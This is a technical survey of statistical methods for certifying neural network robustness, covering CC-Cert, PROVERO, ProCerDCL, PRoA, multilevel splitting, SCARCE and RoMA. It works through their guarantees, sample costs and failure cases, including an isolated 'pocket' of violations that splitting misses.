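The bound holds because exp(t(Z − d)) is never negative and is at least 1 whenever Z ≥ d, so its average can't be smaller than P(Z ≥ d). If the outputs always move by much less than d, a large t makes the bound tiny.

The bound requires the true average of exp(tZ), and the tester has only sample averages. These can be much too low, because rare draws with a large Z may contribute most of the true average. As a precaution, CC-Cert computes the bound for 30 batches of 200 draws, takes the largest result and divides it by 0.9. Pautov and colleagues prove that the chance of still being too low is less than

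(1 / (1 + 2/C²))³⁰

where C is the coefficient of variation of exp(tZ), its standard deviation divided by its mean. If C is 1, the chance is below 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. If C is 10, the formula gives only 55%, and if C is 100 it gives 99%. The theorem assumes that C is about 1.

That assumption fails when violations are rare but severe. Take a classifier with d = 0.4 whose outputs don't move at all for 99.99% of perturbations and swap completely for the remaining 0.01%. Its p is 10⁻⁴, and C is close to 100 when t is large. The chance that all 6,000 draws miss the swaps is 55%. Every sampled Z is then zero, and CC-Cert, which tries values of t up to 10,000, reports a bound of practically zero. More than half the time, it would certify this classifier at 10⁻¹⁰, a million times below the true p. So the bound does not survive the replacement of expectations by sample averages, unless the tester has some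 independent reason to believe that C is small. (The proof also treats t as fixed, while the algorithm picks the most favourable t for each batch after seeing the draws.)

Using a normally trained network, Pautov and colleagues certified an error probability of at most 10⁻¹⁰ for 64.6% of 500 CIFAR-10 images under rotations of up to 10 degrees. A grid search over angles found no error for 73.4% of the images. They took the small gap between such figures as a sign that their bounds were tight. But the gap can't confirm an error probability as low as 10⁻¹⁰, which would take 46 billion random samples without an error at 99% confidence.

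Some of the paper's own results suggest the opposite. For normally trained networks under combined changes of scale and brightness, CC-Cert certified 10.4% of CIFAR-10 images and 13.4% of MNIST images at 10⁻¹⁰, but the grid search found no errors for only 10.2% and 13.0%. If both percentages for each dataset come from the same 500 images, at least three images in total received a certificate even though the search had found an error. Such an error is unlikely to have a probability below 10⁻¹⁰ when only a few parameters vary, although this is possible in principle.

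Pautov and colleagues explain that their method needs fewer draws than Clopper–Pearson because it uses the distribution of Z as well as the count of errors. This is an advantage if the sampled part of the distribution predicts the unsampled part, but we can't establish that from the draws alone. *Towards Compact and Robust DNNs via Compression-aware Sharpness Minimization* (2026) still uses the method and describes the largest of the repeated estimates as a conservative upper bound.

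Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, adapted CC-Cert to detectors of synthetic speech. Because C is generally unknown and varies between transformations, they estimate an upper limit for it from the draws. The estimate helps when the draws include some of the large values. In the example above, 55% of runs include none, so in those runs the estimated C is zero and the false certificate stands. Resampling the same draws, which they suggest when C is large, doesn't help either. Without an assumption about the unsampled tail, 6,000 clean draws show at 99% confidence only that p is at most 0.08%.

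## Sequential tests that stop when the evidence suffices

A tester who fixes the sample size in advance has to make it large enough for the hardest case, but most images need fewer draws. Suppose a user accepts a p of at most 10%, and an image has a p of 30%. About 15 of the first 50 draws will change the label. If p were 10% or less, 15 or more changes would occur in fewer than one in 10,000 such runs, so the tester can already reject the image. Estimating p to within 0.001 would take 2.3 million draws by Hoeffding's formula, but the user only needs to know whether p is above 10%.

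The number of draws needed for a decision depends on how far p is from the threshold θ. Near the threshold, halving the distance roughly quadruples the number. Accepting an image takes at least about ln(1/δ)/θ draws, even if none of them changes the label. Stopping early therefore saves the most draws on images that fail badly and far fewer on images that pass.

The tester doesn't know the distance beforehand. A sequential test, an idea Abraham Wald published in 1945, avoids this problem by letting the tester check the results as they arrive and stop once there is enough evidence to decide. It is difficult to do this without raising the error probability.

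### Why ordinary intervals fail under repeated checks

With the zero-violation rule, extending a run from 4,603 to 6,640 draws after a single label change raises the error probability from 1% to 1.6%. Allowing a further extension to 8,400 draws after two changes raises it to about 2%. Each of the three checks is valid alone, but each adds another chance of a wrong verdict. Repeated checking also makes intervals for larger p less reliable. If a tester computes a 95% interval at ten equally spaced sample sizes, at least one of the ten intervals misses the true value in about 19% of runs.

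With no limit on the number of checks, the guarantee disappears. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, prove this with the law of the iterated logarithm. By this theorem, a running average will eventually be more than any fixed number of standard errors from its true value. A tester who keeps drawing samples until a 99% interval excludes the true p will therefore succeed with probability one. Kueffner and colleagues found this mistake in most earlier statistical tools for Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choices with random outcomes.

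Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, examine "sequential Clopper–Pearson", in which the tester recomputes an exact binomial confidence interval after every draw and stops when it is narrow enough. They classify the method as unsound, even though it uses the exact distribution, because the interval's width depends on the current estimate. The tester therefore tends to stop when the estimate is misleadingly close to 0 or 1.

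### Confidence sequences

One remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and give each an equal share of δ. Another is a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of the intervals contain p. This guarantee holds even if the tester stops at any time and for any reason, so statisticians call it "anytime-valid".

To see how this is possible, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on whether each draw will change the label, at odds that would be fair if p were equal to some value q. If p is q, the gambler can't expect to make money, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the fortune ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. So if it reaches $100, however late, the tester can rule out q with 99% confidence. The interval at any moment consists of the values of q that the tester can't yet rule out.

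Li and colleagues use a betting strategy that needs no guess about p, because it spreads the first dollar over all possible values. After k label changes in n draws, the fortune is

B(k + ½, n − k + ½) / (π qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ)

where B is the beta function. For q = 1% and a run without label changes, the fortune reaches $100 after 851 draws. The zero-violation rule needs 459, so the freedom to stop at any time costs a little under a factor of two here.

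Another construction, called stitching, divides δ among successive doublings of the sample size. Shares of δ/2, δ/6, δ/12 and so on add up to δ, so the tester can continue for ever. The shares have to shrink quickly enough. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests how often a language model's answers are false, uses the half-width

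√(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

This amounts to shares of δ, δ/2, δ/3 and so on, whose sum grows without limit. At p = ½, the average is certain to leave this band eventually. The error is unlikely to matter for small p, where results vary much less than Hoeffding's inequality allows for, but it shows that sequential guarantees are easy to get wrong.

### PROVERO

PROVERO avoids repeated looks at the same data by running a series of separate fixed-sample tests, cheap ones first. Its building block is a procedure called the Tester, which takes two values θ₁ < θ₂ and decides whether p is below θ₁ or above θ₂. It draws

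N = (√(3θ₁) + √(2θ₂))² / (θ₂ − θ₁)² × ln(1/δ)

perturbations and compares the share of label changes with a cut-off t between the two values. A share of at most t gives "Yes" and a larger share gives "No".

The formula comes from two Chernoff bounds. If p is θ₁, the chance that the share exceeds t is at most exp(−N(t − θ₁)²/(3θ₁)). If p is θ₂, the chance that it falls to t or below is at most exp(−N(θ₂ − t)²/(2θ₂)). Setting both equal to δ gives N and t. The Tester's answer has no guarantee when p lies between θ₁ and θ₂.

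The Tester needs fewer samples when the gap between θ₁ and θ₂ is wide, because N falls with the square of the gap. PROVERO therefore begins with wide intervals on both sides of θ. A proving interval ends at θ, so a "Yes" there shows that p is below θ. A refuting interval begins at θ + η, where η is the margin, and a "No" there shows that p is above θ. PROVERO alternates between the two kinds and stops at the first "Yes" on a proving interval or "No" on a refuting one. It ignores any other answer and halves the width of the next interval on that side. Once the intervals have shrunk to width η, PROVERO decides with a final test on the interval from θ to θ + η.

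Before starting, PROVERO computes an upper limit on the number of tests,

m = 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η)

(leaving out any logarithm that is negative), and gives each test an error budget of δ/m. PROVERO can return a wrong verdict only if the test that ends the run is wrong. By the union bound, the chance that any of at most m tests is wrong is no more than m × δ/m = δ.

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the method with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true p of 0.3. Here m is 19.5, so each test has an error budget of about 0.0005. Their algorithm then most likely runs as follows:

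| Interval | Draws | Rule for stopping | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving, 0 to 0.1 | 152 | "Yes" if no label changes | Continue |
| Refuting, 0.101 to 1 | 37 | "No" if more than 35.3% change | Continue |
| Proving, 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,110 | "Yes" if at most 7.3% change | Continue |
| Refuting, 0.101 to 0.5505 | 96 | "No" if more than 25.6% change | "No" |

The total is 2,395 draws, whereas Baluta and colleagues give 4,246 for this case. About one run in five ends at the second test, after 189 draws. The third test uses most of the draws. It is meant to prove that p is below 0.1, even though about 57 of the first 189 draws have changed the label. PROVERO can't use those earlier draws because each test starts with fresh ones. The confidence sequence above would typically rule out every p up to 0.101 after about 50 draws.

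### How much PROVERO saves

Baluta and colleagues compared PROVERO with a method that estimates p and checks whether it is above or below θ + η/2. They gave this baseline 12 ln(1/δ)/η² draws, which is 55 million in the example. On networks for MNIST digits, with θ = 0.0001 and η = 0.001, PROVERO used an average of 80,424 draws per image, 687 times fewer than the baseline. With θ = η = 0.01, they reported 27 times fewer draws.

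For three large networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, PROVERO used an average of 645,000 to 664,000 draws per image with θ = η = 0.001, a reported 74-fold saving. A single run at these settings can take at most about 177,000 draws, so the averages probably combine the draws for all four radii tested on each image. If so, the saving per run is about four times larger than reported.

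However, the baseline takes far more draws than it needs. To fall on the correct side of θ + η/2, an estimate must be accurate to within η/2. Hoeffding's inequality gives this accuracy with 2 ln(1/δ)/η² draws, a sixth of the baseline number. Compared with Hoeffding, the savings fall from factors of 27 and 687 to about 4 and 115.

A single call to PROVERO's own Tester, on the interval from θ to θ + η with the whole of δ, is cheaper still:

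| Setting (δ = 0.01) | Baseline | Hoeffding | PROVERO | One Tester call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = η = 0.01 | 553,000 | 92,000 | 20,753 | 6,400 |
| θ = 0.0001, η = 0.001 | 55.3 million | 9.2 million | 80,424 | 19,000 |
| θ = η = 0.001 | 55.3 million | 9.2 million | about 164,000 | 64,000 |

The 20,753 draws come from a network that adds random noise to its computations. The last PROVERO figure is a quarter of the ImageNet averages. The single call gives the same kind of answer with a quarter to two fifths of PROVERO's draws. So the savings come from the Chernoff bound, which suits small p, and the series of tests makes the method slower on these images.

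The reason is that θ is no larger than η in any of these settings. The first proving interval, from 0 to θ, is therefore no wider than η, and the algorithm skips proving intervals that narrow. PROVERO can still reject early, but it must run every refuting test on a robust image before the last test can accept it. All the tests for the MNIST setting add up to about 83,120 draws, and Baluta and colleagues report a median of 83,121.

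The refuting tests also use a Chernoff bound where it doesn't hold. The bound with the constant 3 requires t − θ₁ to be no larger than θ₁, and the wide refuting intervals violate this condition. With θ = η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the first refuting test draws 17 perturbations and answers "No" if any of them changes the label. An image with p = 0.001 should get a "Yes" at least 99% of the time, but this test alone rejects it in 1.7% of runs. The bound against wrong acceptances has no such condition, so a "Yes" from PROVERO remains as reliable as Baluta and colleagues state.

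### What a verdict asserts

Li and colleagues use PROVERO as the baseline for their own tool, ProCerDCL. It takes the same θ, η and δ but has a third verdict, "None", for insufficient evidence. The two tools make different promises about the same image, each with an error probability of at most δ:

| True value of p | PROVERO's answer | ProCerDCL's answer |
|---|---|---|
| At most θ | "Yes" | "Yes" or "None" |
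| Between θ and θ + η | "Yes" or "No" | "None" |
| Above θ + η | "No" | "No" or "None" |

The middle row determines what a user can conclude. PROVERO may return "Yes" for any p up to θ + η, so its "Yes" shows only that p is at most θ + η. In the MNIST experiment, which tests whether p is below 0.0001, a "Yes" establishes that p is at most 0.0011, eleven times the threshold. The zero-violation rule could establish the same bound from 4,185 clean draws. ProCerDCL counts any "Yes" or "No" in the middle row as an error, so its "Yes" means that p is at most θ, and its "No" means that p is above θ + η.

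ProCerDCL's contract is stricter about wrong answers but doesn't require any answers. A tool that always returned "None" would satisfy it. How often ProCerDCL reaches a verdict is therefore a question for experiments, whereas PROVERO's contract requires a correct answer outside the middle band. (In practice PROVERO's implementation also failed to reach a verdict in up to 5% of cases.)

### One test in place of many

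ProCerDCL replaces the series of intervals with a single stream of draws. At each check, it computes a lower and an upper confidence limit for p. It returns "Yes" if the upper limit is at most θ and "No" if the lower limit is above θ + η. If neither happens before a maximum number of draws, it returns "None". The maximum comes from the Tester's formula and is 22,105 with the default settings of θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%.

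Li and colleagues tried two kinds of limits. The first uses Clopper–Pearson intervals and divides δ equally among the checks. With a check after every draw, each interval is allowed an error probability of δ/22,105, split equally between its two limits. The number of draws grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so even with this small allowance a clean run leads to a "Yes" after 1,523 draws. The second is the confidence sequence built from the betting strategy, which needs 851.

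The two-pixel picture, whose p is 0.5%, passed the 299-draw test only 22% of the time. With the confidence sequence, ProCerDCL would accept it after roughly 6,000 draws. A fixed-sample test that reliably accepts this picture needs about as many draws, but the tester would have to know p in advance to choose that number.

To compare ProCerDCL with PROVERO, Li and colleagues searched for the largest radius at which each method still returned "Yes" for each of 50 images, on four combinations of network and dataset. PROVERO needed between 349,000 and 509,000 draws per search, while ProCerDCL needed 96,000 to 143,000 with Clopper–Pearson intervals and 83,000 to 130,000 with the confidence sequence. PROVERO thus needed between 3.6 and 4.2 times as many draws, even though its guarantee is weaker.

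They also ran a version of ProCerDCL that must answer "Yes" or "No", as PROVERO must, which makes the comparison fairer. This version kept PROVERO's series of intervals but reused the same draws from one test to the next. PROVERO used 2.3 to 2.4 times as many draws. When the answer was not forced, dropping the intervals saved another fifth to a quarter of the draws. In simulations with θ as high as 50%, the series never used fewer draws than the single test. This agrees with the calculation for PROVERO's own experiments, where a single Tester call used fewer draws than the whole series.

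Inconclusive tests account for 61% of ProCerDCL's draws in these searches. The search doubles the radius until an image no longer gets a "Yes", then repeatedly halves the remaining range. It therefore spends most of its time at radii where p is close to θ, and a test there usually runs to the maximum number of draws and returns "None". In 43% of the searches, the last test ended this way between θ and θ + η. A lower maximum would save draws but leave more tests without a verdict.

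The test at each radius also adds its own error probability δ. A search can involve 22 to 32 tests, so the confidence that all of its verdicts are right is only 68% to 78%. Li and colleagues found that dividing δ among the tests restores 99% confidence, takes about 1.5 times the computation, and changes the radius by less than 1%.

ProCerDCL was run 1,000 times at each of 12 known values of p to measure how often it reaches a verdict. It never returned "Yes" when p was above the band or "No" when p was below it. It returned the correct answer in every run when p was at most θ/2 or at least 2(θ + η). Close to the threshold, it returned "None" in 88% to 100% of runs. With these settings, a user can expect a clear answer unless p is within about a factor of two of the threshold.

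### Checking compiled networks

ProCerDCL is mainly meant for checking network compilers. Compiling changes the order of arithmetic operations and hence the rounding, which can change a label. A violation here is a perturbed image that the original and compiled networks label differently, so every draw requires running both.

With θ = 0.001, Li and colleagues tested 840 image-compiler combinations from 21 tasks. ProCerDCL accepted 817, rejected 4 and returned "None" for 19, after a median of 13,312 draws. They also tested two documented compiler bugs, one of which made a network use a cruder method of interpolating between pixels. For that bug, ProCerDCL rejected the faulty version on all 30 test images, after a median of about 1,000 draws, and accepted the repaired version on all 30.

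The second bug affected some images much more than others. ProCerDCL rejected the faulty network on 21 of 30 images and returned "None" on 6, but it accepted the other 3 because the fault hardly ever changed the label near those images. A certificate for one image is therefore weak evidence that the compiler works in general. Ordinary testing on unperturbed images also exposed both bugs, so these cases don't show that ProCerDCL finds bugs that other tests miss.

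### PRoA's adaptive bound

PRoA, the tool for rotations, blur and other functional perturbations, is also sequential. Zhang and colleagues start from Hoeffding's inequality and widen the allowance so that it holds at all sample sizes at once. After n draws, the allowance is

ε = √((0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n)

PRoA draws samples in batches. After each batch, it certifies the image if the observed share of failures plus ε is at most the tolerance, and stops without certifying it if the share minus ε is above the tolerance. Otherwise it draws another batch, up to a limit on the total number of samples. For δ = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, ε is 2.7%, compared with 1.6% for the ordinary two-sided Hoeffding allowance.

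PRoA uses CC-Cert's criterion, which counts a draw as a failure if a softmax output moves by at least half the gap between the top two. Some of these failures leave the label unchanged, so the share of draws that change the label can be no larger than the failure rate. A certificate is therefore still valid, but a refusal to certify doesn't show that p exceeds the tolerance.

Zhang and colleagues ran PRoA on 500 ImageNet photographs with a tolerance of 5% and δ = 10⁻¹⁰. For a ResNet with 26 million parameters, PRoA needed an average of 5,820 draws per image under rotation and certified 54% of the images. Under blur, most images failed clearly, so it needed only 2,420 draws and certified 17%. For a vision transformer, a larger network of a different design, it needed 9,950 draws under changes of brightness and contrast.

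Even with a tolerance as loose as 5% and no failures, PRoA needs at least about 6,900 draws to certify an image. An exact binomial bound with a fixed sample size needs 449, and the betting confidence sequence, which also allows early stopping, needs about 520. So nearly all of PRoA's extra draws are due to Hoeffding's inequality rather than early stopping.

The number of draws required also leaves some images without a verdict. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with the same tolerance and δ, Zhang and colleagues set a limit of 10,000 draws. At that point ε is still 4.2%, so PRoA certifies an image only if at most 0.8% of its draws have failed. The test reached the limit for 14 of 500 images.

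### Networks with random weights

In a Bayesian neural network, training produces a probability distribution over the weights instead of one fixed set. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, estimate the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights has an adversarial example within a given region around an input. For each sampled set of weights, they use a deterministic verifier to find the worst perturbation in the region. Because only the weights are random, a sampled network with an adversarial example counts as non-robust even if random noise would almost never produce that example.

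Each sample requires a verification, which takes a lot of computation. Cardelli and colleagues accept a 7.5% chance that the estimate is off by more than 0.075, for which Hoeffding's inequality requires 292 samples. They instead use a bound by Pascal Massart that requires fewer samples when the probability is near 0 or 1. After each sample, they compute a 95% confidence interval for the probability, find the largest number of samples Massart's bound requires for any value in the interval, and stop once they have that many. If the interval lies entirely below 0.1, they need at most 171 samples. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, a run in which every sample gives the same result can stop after 94.

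Testing one image took about 120 seconds on average. The verifier couldn't handle whole images, so the experiments with it varied only a small patch of two MNIST digits. For whole images of digits and traffic signs, the study used known attacks instead. It therefore estimated the probability that an attack succeeds, which may be lower than the probability that an adversarial example exists.

Their stopping rule has the weakness of repeated checks because it recomputes the interval at the full 95% level after every sample. Budde and colleagues describe the underlying scheme as sound when it is used in two steps, first computing a rough interval and then taking a fixed number of further samples. That proof doesn't cover an interval that changes after each sample. The practical effect is probably small because the bounds are conservative. With 292 samples and a true probability of one half,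 the estimate is off by more than 0.075 only about 1% of the time. Replacing the repeated intervals with a confidence sequence would close the gap in the proof and require a modest number of extra verifications.

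## Estimating violations too rare for plain sampling

A tester who wants to show that p is at most 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence needs about 4.6 billion draws without a label change, and stopping early does not help. Limits this small come from engineering. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aviation guidance that the most serious failures should have a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation.

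Measuring a small p takes even more draws than bounding it. After n draws, the estimate k/n typically has a relative error of √((1 − p)/(np)), so a relative error of r requires about 1/(p·r²) draws. *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling* (Beh, Morio and Simatos, 2026) gives the example of a failure with probability 10⁻⁷, which takes about a billion draws to measure to within 10%. For p = 3 × 10⁻⁸, the same precision takes 3.3 billion draws. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to make 5 million draws from a network with two million parameters. At that speed, 3.3 billion draws would take four weeks for a single image.

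Importance sampling is one standard remedy. The tester draws from a different distribution, under which violations are common, and gives each draw a weight that corrects for the change. This works well when the input has few dimensions. A popular way to find a suitable distribution is the cross-entropy method, which according to Beh and colleagues performs well up to about ten dimensions and then quickly deteriorates. An image of a handwritten digit has 784 dimensions, so Webb and colleagues instead used multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris had described in 1951 for estimating how many particles pass through a barrier.

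### Splitting a small probability into larger ones

A plain count records only whether the property function s(x), the strongest rival's lead over the original class, reaches 0. Splitting also uses how close each draw came. The tester picks a series of rising levels L₁ < L₂ < … that ends at 0, and writes p as a product:

p = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the previous level)

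For the two-pixel picture, s is −0.36 before any noise. One draw in ten raises s to −0.14 or more, one in ten of those reaches −0.017, and half of those reach 0. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 gives the correct p of 0.5%. Each factor is large enough to estimate from a modest sample, even when the product is tiny.

In the adaptive version, the draws themselves determine the levels:

1. Draw N perturbed images and compute s for each.
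2. Set the level so that a chosen fraction ρ of the images, usually a tenth, lies at or above it. If that level would be above 0, use 0.
3. Record the share of images at or above the level and discard the others.
4. Copy survivors at random until there are N images again.
5. Move each copy M random steps, never letting s fall below the level.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the level is 0. The product of the recorded shares estimates p.

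Step 5 is necessary because the N copies contain only about N/10 different images. Webb and colleagues move the copies with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a small random change to the current image. Under uniform noise, the algorithm accepts the change if the new image lies within the radius and still has a high enough s. Otherwise it keeps the current image. After many steps, the copies are spread over the region above the level as if the tester had drawn them directly from that region. Webb and colleagues adjust the step size so that roughly 23% of proposals are accepted.

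If the region contains no violations, the level never reaches 0, but the running product keeps shrinking. The tester can therefore stop once the product falls below a chosen value, P_min, and report an estimate of zero. Webb and colleagues set P_min as low as e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, in one experiment.

### Counting the evaluations

With ρ = 0.1, a p of 3 × 10⁻⁸ takes seven levels that each contribute a factor of 0.1, followed by a last factor of 0.3. Webb and colleagues mostly used N = 10,000 and M = 1,000. With these settings, each of the seven rounds of moves takes up to 10 million runs of the network, or about 70 million in total.

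If the moves worked perfectly, the squared relative error of the product would be roughly the sum of (1 − P)/(N·P) over the factors P. Here the sum is (7 × 9 + 2.3)/10,000, so the typical error is about 8%. Plain sampling would need 5.1 billion draws to match that error, about 70 times as many as the splitting run. Making p a hundred million times smaller would add only eight levels to the splitting run, but it would multiply the number of plain draws needed by a hundred million.

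Splitting wastes computation when violations are common. For the two-pixel picture, it would need two rounds of moves, or 20 million runs, while 20,000 plain draws measure p to within 10%. At these settings, splitting takes less computation than plain sampling only when p is below a few in a million.

A splitting run that gives a nonzero estimate also produces perturbed images that violate the property. The tester can prove that violations exist by checking one of these images directly.

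### Where the true answer is known

Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. The network has only six inputs, so formal verifiers had already determined that 172 of the 500 properties in the test set could be violated and the other 328 could not. Splitting found violations of all 172 and gave an estimate of zero for the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per property also got the 328 right, but it missed the violations of 8 of the 172. A typical splitting run took 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling.

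Where violations were common enough for plain sampling, the two estimates agreed closely. Plain sampling missed eight violations. Its 10 billion draws would miss a violation with a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ less than 1% of the time, so most of the eight are probably rarer than that. The verifiers had established only that these violations exist, so nothing in the experiment checks the probabilities that splitting assigned to them.

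Among properties with p above about 3 × 10⁻⁷, where plain sampling gives a reliable value, keeping a quarter or half of the images at each level biased the estimates for the rarer violations more than keeping a tenth did. A likely reason is that errors from imperfect moves accumulate over the levels, and keeping half requires 25 levels for a p of 3 × 10⁻⁸. More moves per level reduced the bias. Changing N between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference.

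Images have far more inputs, so the moves need more steps to spread the copies out. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST digits and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about four times as many inputs, needed more steps for similar accuracy. For the largest network, which had two million parameters and was trained on photographs in 100 classes, memory limited Webb and colleagues to N = 300, and each estimate took 5 to 15 minutes.

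In all three cases, splitting agreed with plain sampling at radii large enough for plain sampling to work. At smaller radii, the estimates stabilized as M increased and varied little over 30 repetitions. This is weaker evidence that they are correct, because repeated runs can give similar wrong answers.

### A pocket that splitting misses

Splitting has no equivalent of the binomial guarantee for plain counts, so its estimate comes with no error budget δ. Its later samples are generated from the few earlier samples that survived, and how independent they become depends on the shape of s. The estimate is unbiased if each round of moves produces perfect draws from the region above the level, but nobody can guarantee this after a finite number of steps.

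This can go badly wrong. Suppose s rises steadily from left to right across the range of perturbations and reaches −0.1 at the right-hand edge, so there are no violations there. A pocket at the far left has probability 10⁻⁶, and inside it s climbs steeply to 1. The true p is 10⁻⁶.

In 99% of runs, all 10,000 initial draws miss the pocket. The tester discards the images on the left and keeps the 10% furthest to the right. Every image between these and the pocket is now below the level, and the steps are too short to jump across the gap. The levels rise towards −0.1, the running product falls below P_min, and the estimate is zero. With P_min = 10⁻¹⁰, the tester has by then run the network about 100 million times, whereas plain sampling would have found the pocket with 99% probability in 4.6 million draws.

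In the remaining 1% of runs, an initial draw lands in the pocket. It has the highest score, so it survives, and its copies multiply about tenfold at each level. After three levels they make up a tenth of the images, and the final estimate is about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all runs, but no single run comes close to the true value. Repeating the run doesn't reliably reveal the problem, because 30 runs in a row all give zero 74% of the time.

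Splitting works best when s rises gradually towards the violations. This is plausible for pixel noise if Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy were right that networks behave almost linearly around an image, but less plausible for a network with an isolated fault. Combining splitting with plain sampling is a sensible precaution. If 4.6 million plain draws produce no violations, then p is at most 10⁻⁶ with 99% confidence, even if the violations are confined to small, isolated regions. Only a claim that p is smaller still would then depend on splitting.

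### One image at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test with a stated error probability. The user sets a critical value for p, and the test classifies the network as robust around the image if p appears to be smaller. The method uses the "last particle" form of splitting, where a particle is one of the N images. At each step, it replaces only the image with the lowest s with a moved copy of another, rather than discarding nine tenths of the images at once.

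If every replacement is an independent draw from the region above the discarded score, the number of replacements before all N images are violations follows a Poisson distribution with mean N·ln(1/p). This holds for any N, so the guarantee doesn't require a large sample. Tit and colleagues ran most of their experiments with N = 2.

With N = 2 and a critical value of 10⁻⁶, an image whose p is 10⁻⁶ or more needs at most 27.6 replacements on average, and the chance that it needs 42 or more is below 1%. A tester who reaches the 42nd replacement can therefore state with 99% confidence that p is below 10⁻⁶. At 100 moves per replacement, this takes about 4,200 runs of the network, compared with 4.6 million plain samples with no violation. The test often fails to accept robust images, however. An image with a p of 10⁻⁸ needs 37 replacements on average and passes only about one time in five. Using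 more particles raises that pass rate but requires proportionally more runs.

The 1% covers chance variation in the number of replacements, provided that the replacements are independent draws, but it doesn't cover failed moves. In the pocket example, both initial images practically always miss the pocket and their copies never reach it, so the test would certify in almost every run that p is below 10⁻⁷, although p is 10⁻⁶.

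Better moves would make the assumption more nearly true. Webb and colleagues had suggested using gradients, which show how s changes with each pixel and therefore which small changes raise it fastest. *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023) proposes a gradient-based estimator and describes it as highly efficient. Software for training networks routinely computes gradients, but the tester needs access to the network's internals, which plain sampling and ordinary splitting do not require. Gradients also describe only how s changes close to an image, so they can guide the search towards a violation if s rises along the way, but they cannot reveal a distant, isolated region of violations.

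### Learning what to measure

Splitting needs a score that rises as failure approaches. For a classifier, s is an obvious choice, but there isn't one when the failure is a language model giving a harmful answer. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes learning a score from examples. A neural network converts each input into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a "ruler" measures how close that embedding is to those of known failures. The method then uses this score in ordinary splitting, which engineers call subset simulation.

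The first test used 100 MNIST digits and treated the estimate from a million plain draws per digit as the true p, which averaged 0.403%. The five best rulers gave averages between 0.402% and 0.403%, while an existing version of subset simulation gave 0.96%. The mean absolute error was about 400 to 500 times smaller with the rulers than with the existing version.

But a p of 0.4% isn't rare. Estimation with the learned scores took 661,000 to 715,000 network runs per digit, only about a third fewer than the million plain draws used to compute the reference value, and 25,000 plain draws would measure such a p to within 10%. The experiment shows that a learned score can work better than a badly tuned one, but it doesn't test the method at probabilities where splitting is worth using. Building a learned score also requires examples of failures, which are hard to find at those probabilities.

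The language model experiments estimate how often users would get harmful answers from Llama-3.1-8B if a fraction η of them were attackers. Another model, Llama Guard, classifies the answers and provides the embeddings. For η between 0.1% and 10%, the best ruler's estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The ruler family based on distance to the centre of the known failures, which had done well on digits, was off by 57%.

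The reference values were uncertain by about 28%. Wang and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the attack success rate, which was 5% to 25%, by η, rather than by measuring rare events. Their estimator also applies a correction factor computed from labelled successes and failures, which are already enough to estimate how often attacks succeed. When they switched to another type of attack without recomputing the factor, the estimate was about 42% too low. Recomputing it reduced the error to 2.9%.

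SCARCE also has a guarantee, which again assumes that the moves work well enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true probability, or 20 times at δ = 0.05. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is loose, but the direction matters more for safety. The guarantee limits overestimates, whereas a user who wants to know that p is small needs a limit on underestimates. An estimate of zero always satisfies the guarantee, even in the pocket example.

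### Fitting a normal curve

Levy and Katz's method, RoMA, avoids both long runs and splitting by assuming a shape for the distribution of scores. For each perturbed image, it records the highest softmax output among the wrong classes. It fits a normal curve to these values and calculates the fraction of the area under the curve that lies above a threshold, often 0.6. In one CIFAR-10 example, the recorded outputs had a mean of 0.499 and a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, so RoMA estimates the probability of exceeding it at about 4%.

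With a threshold of 60%, RoMA ignores label changes in which the winning class's output is below 60%. Levy and Katz argue that a safety-critical system would warn its operator in such cases. RoMA therefore estimates the probability of confident errors, which can be smaller than p.

The outputs usually don't follow a normal curve. Before fitting one, RoMA checks whether the outputs are compatible with it using the Anderson–Darling test, which gives extra weight to the extremes. The outputs passed for fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. For the other images, RoMA transforms the values with the Box–Cox formula, (x^λ − 1)/λ, choosing λ to make them look as normal as possible, and gives no result if they fail the test again. With the transformation, RoMA produced a result in 82% of cases in an experiment with many radii and in 90% at a radius of 0.04.

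Passing the test means only that the sample showed no clear departure from a normal curve. It doesn't guarantee that the result is sound, although Levy and Katz say it does. The far tail must depart somewhat from a normal curve, because softmax outputs never exceed 1 and a normal curve has no upper limit.

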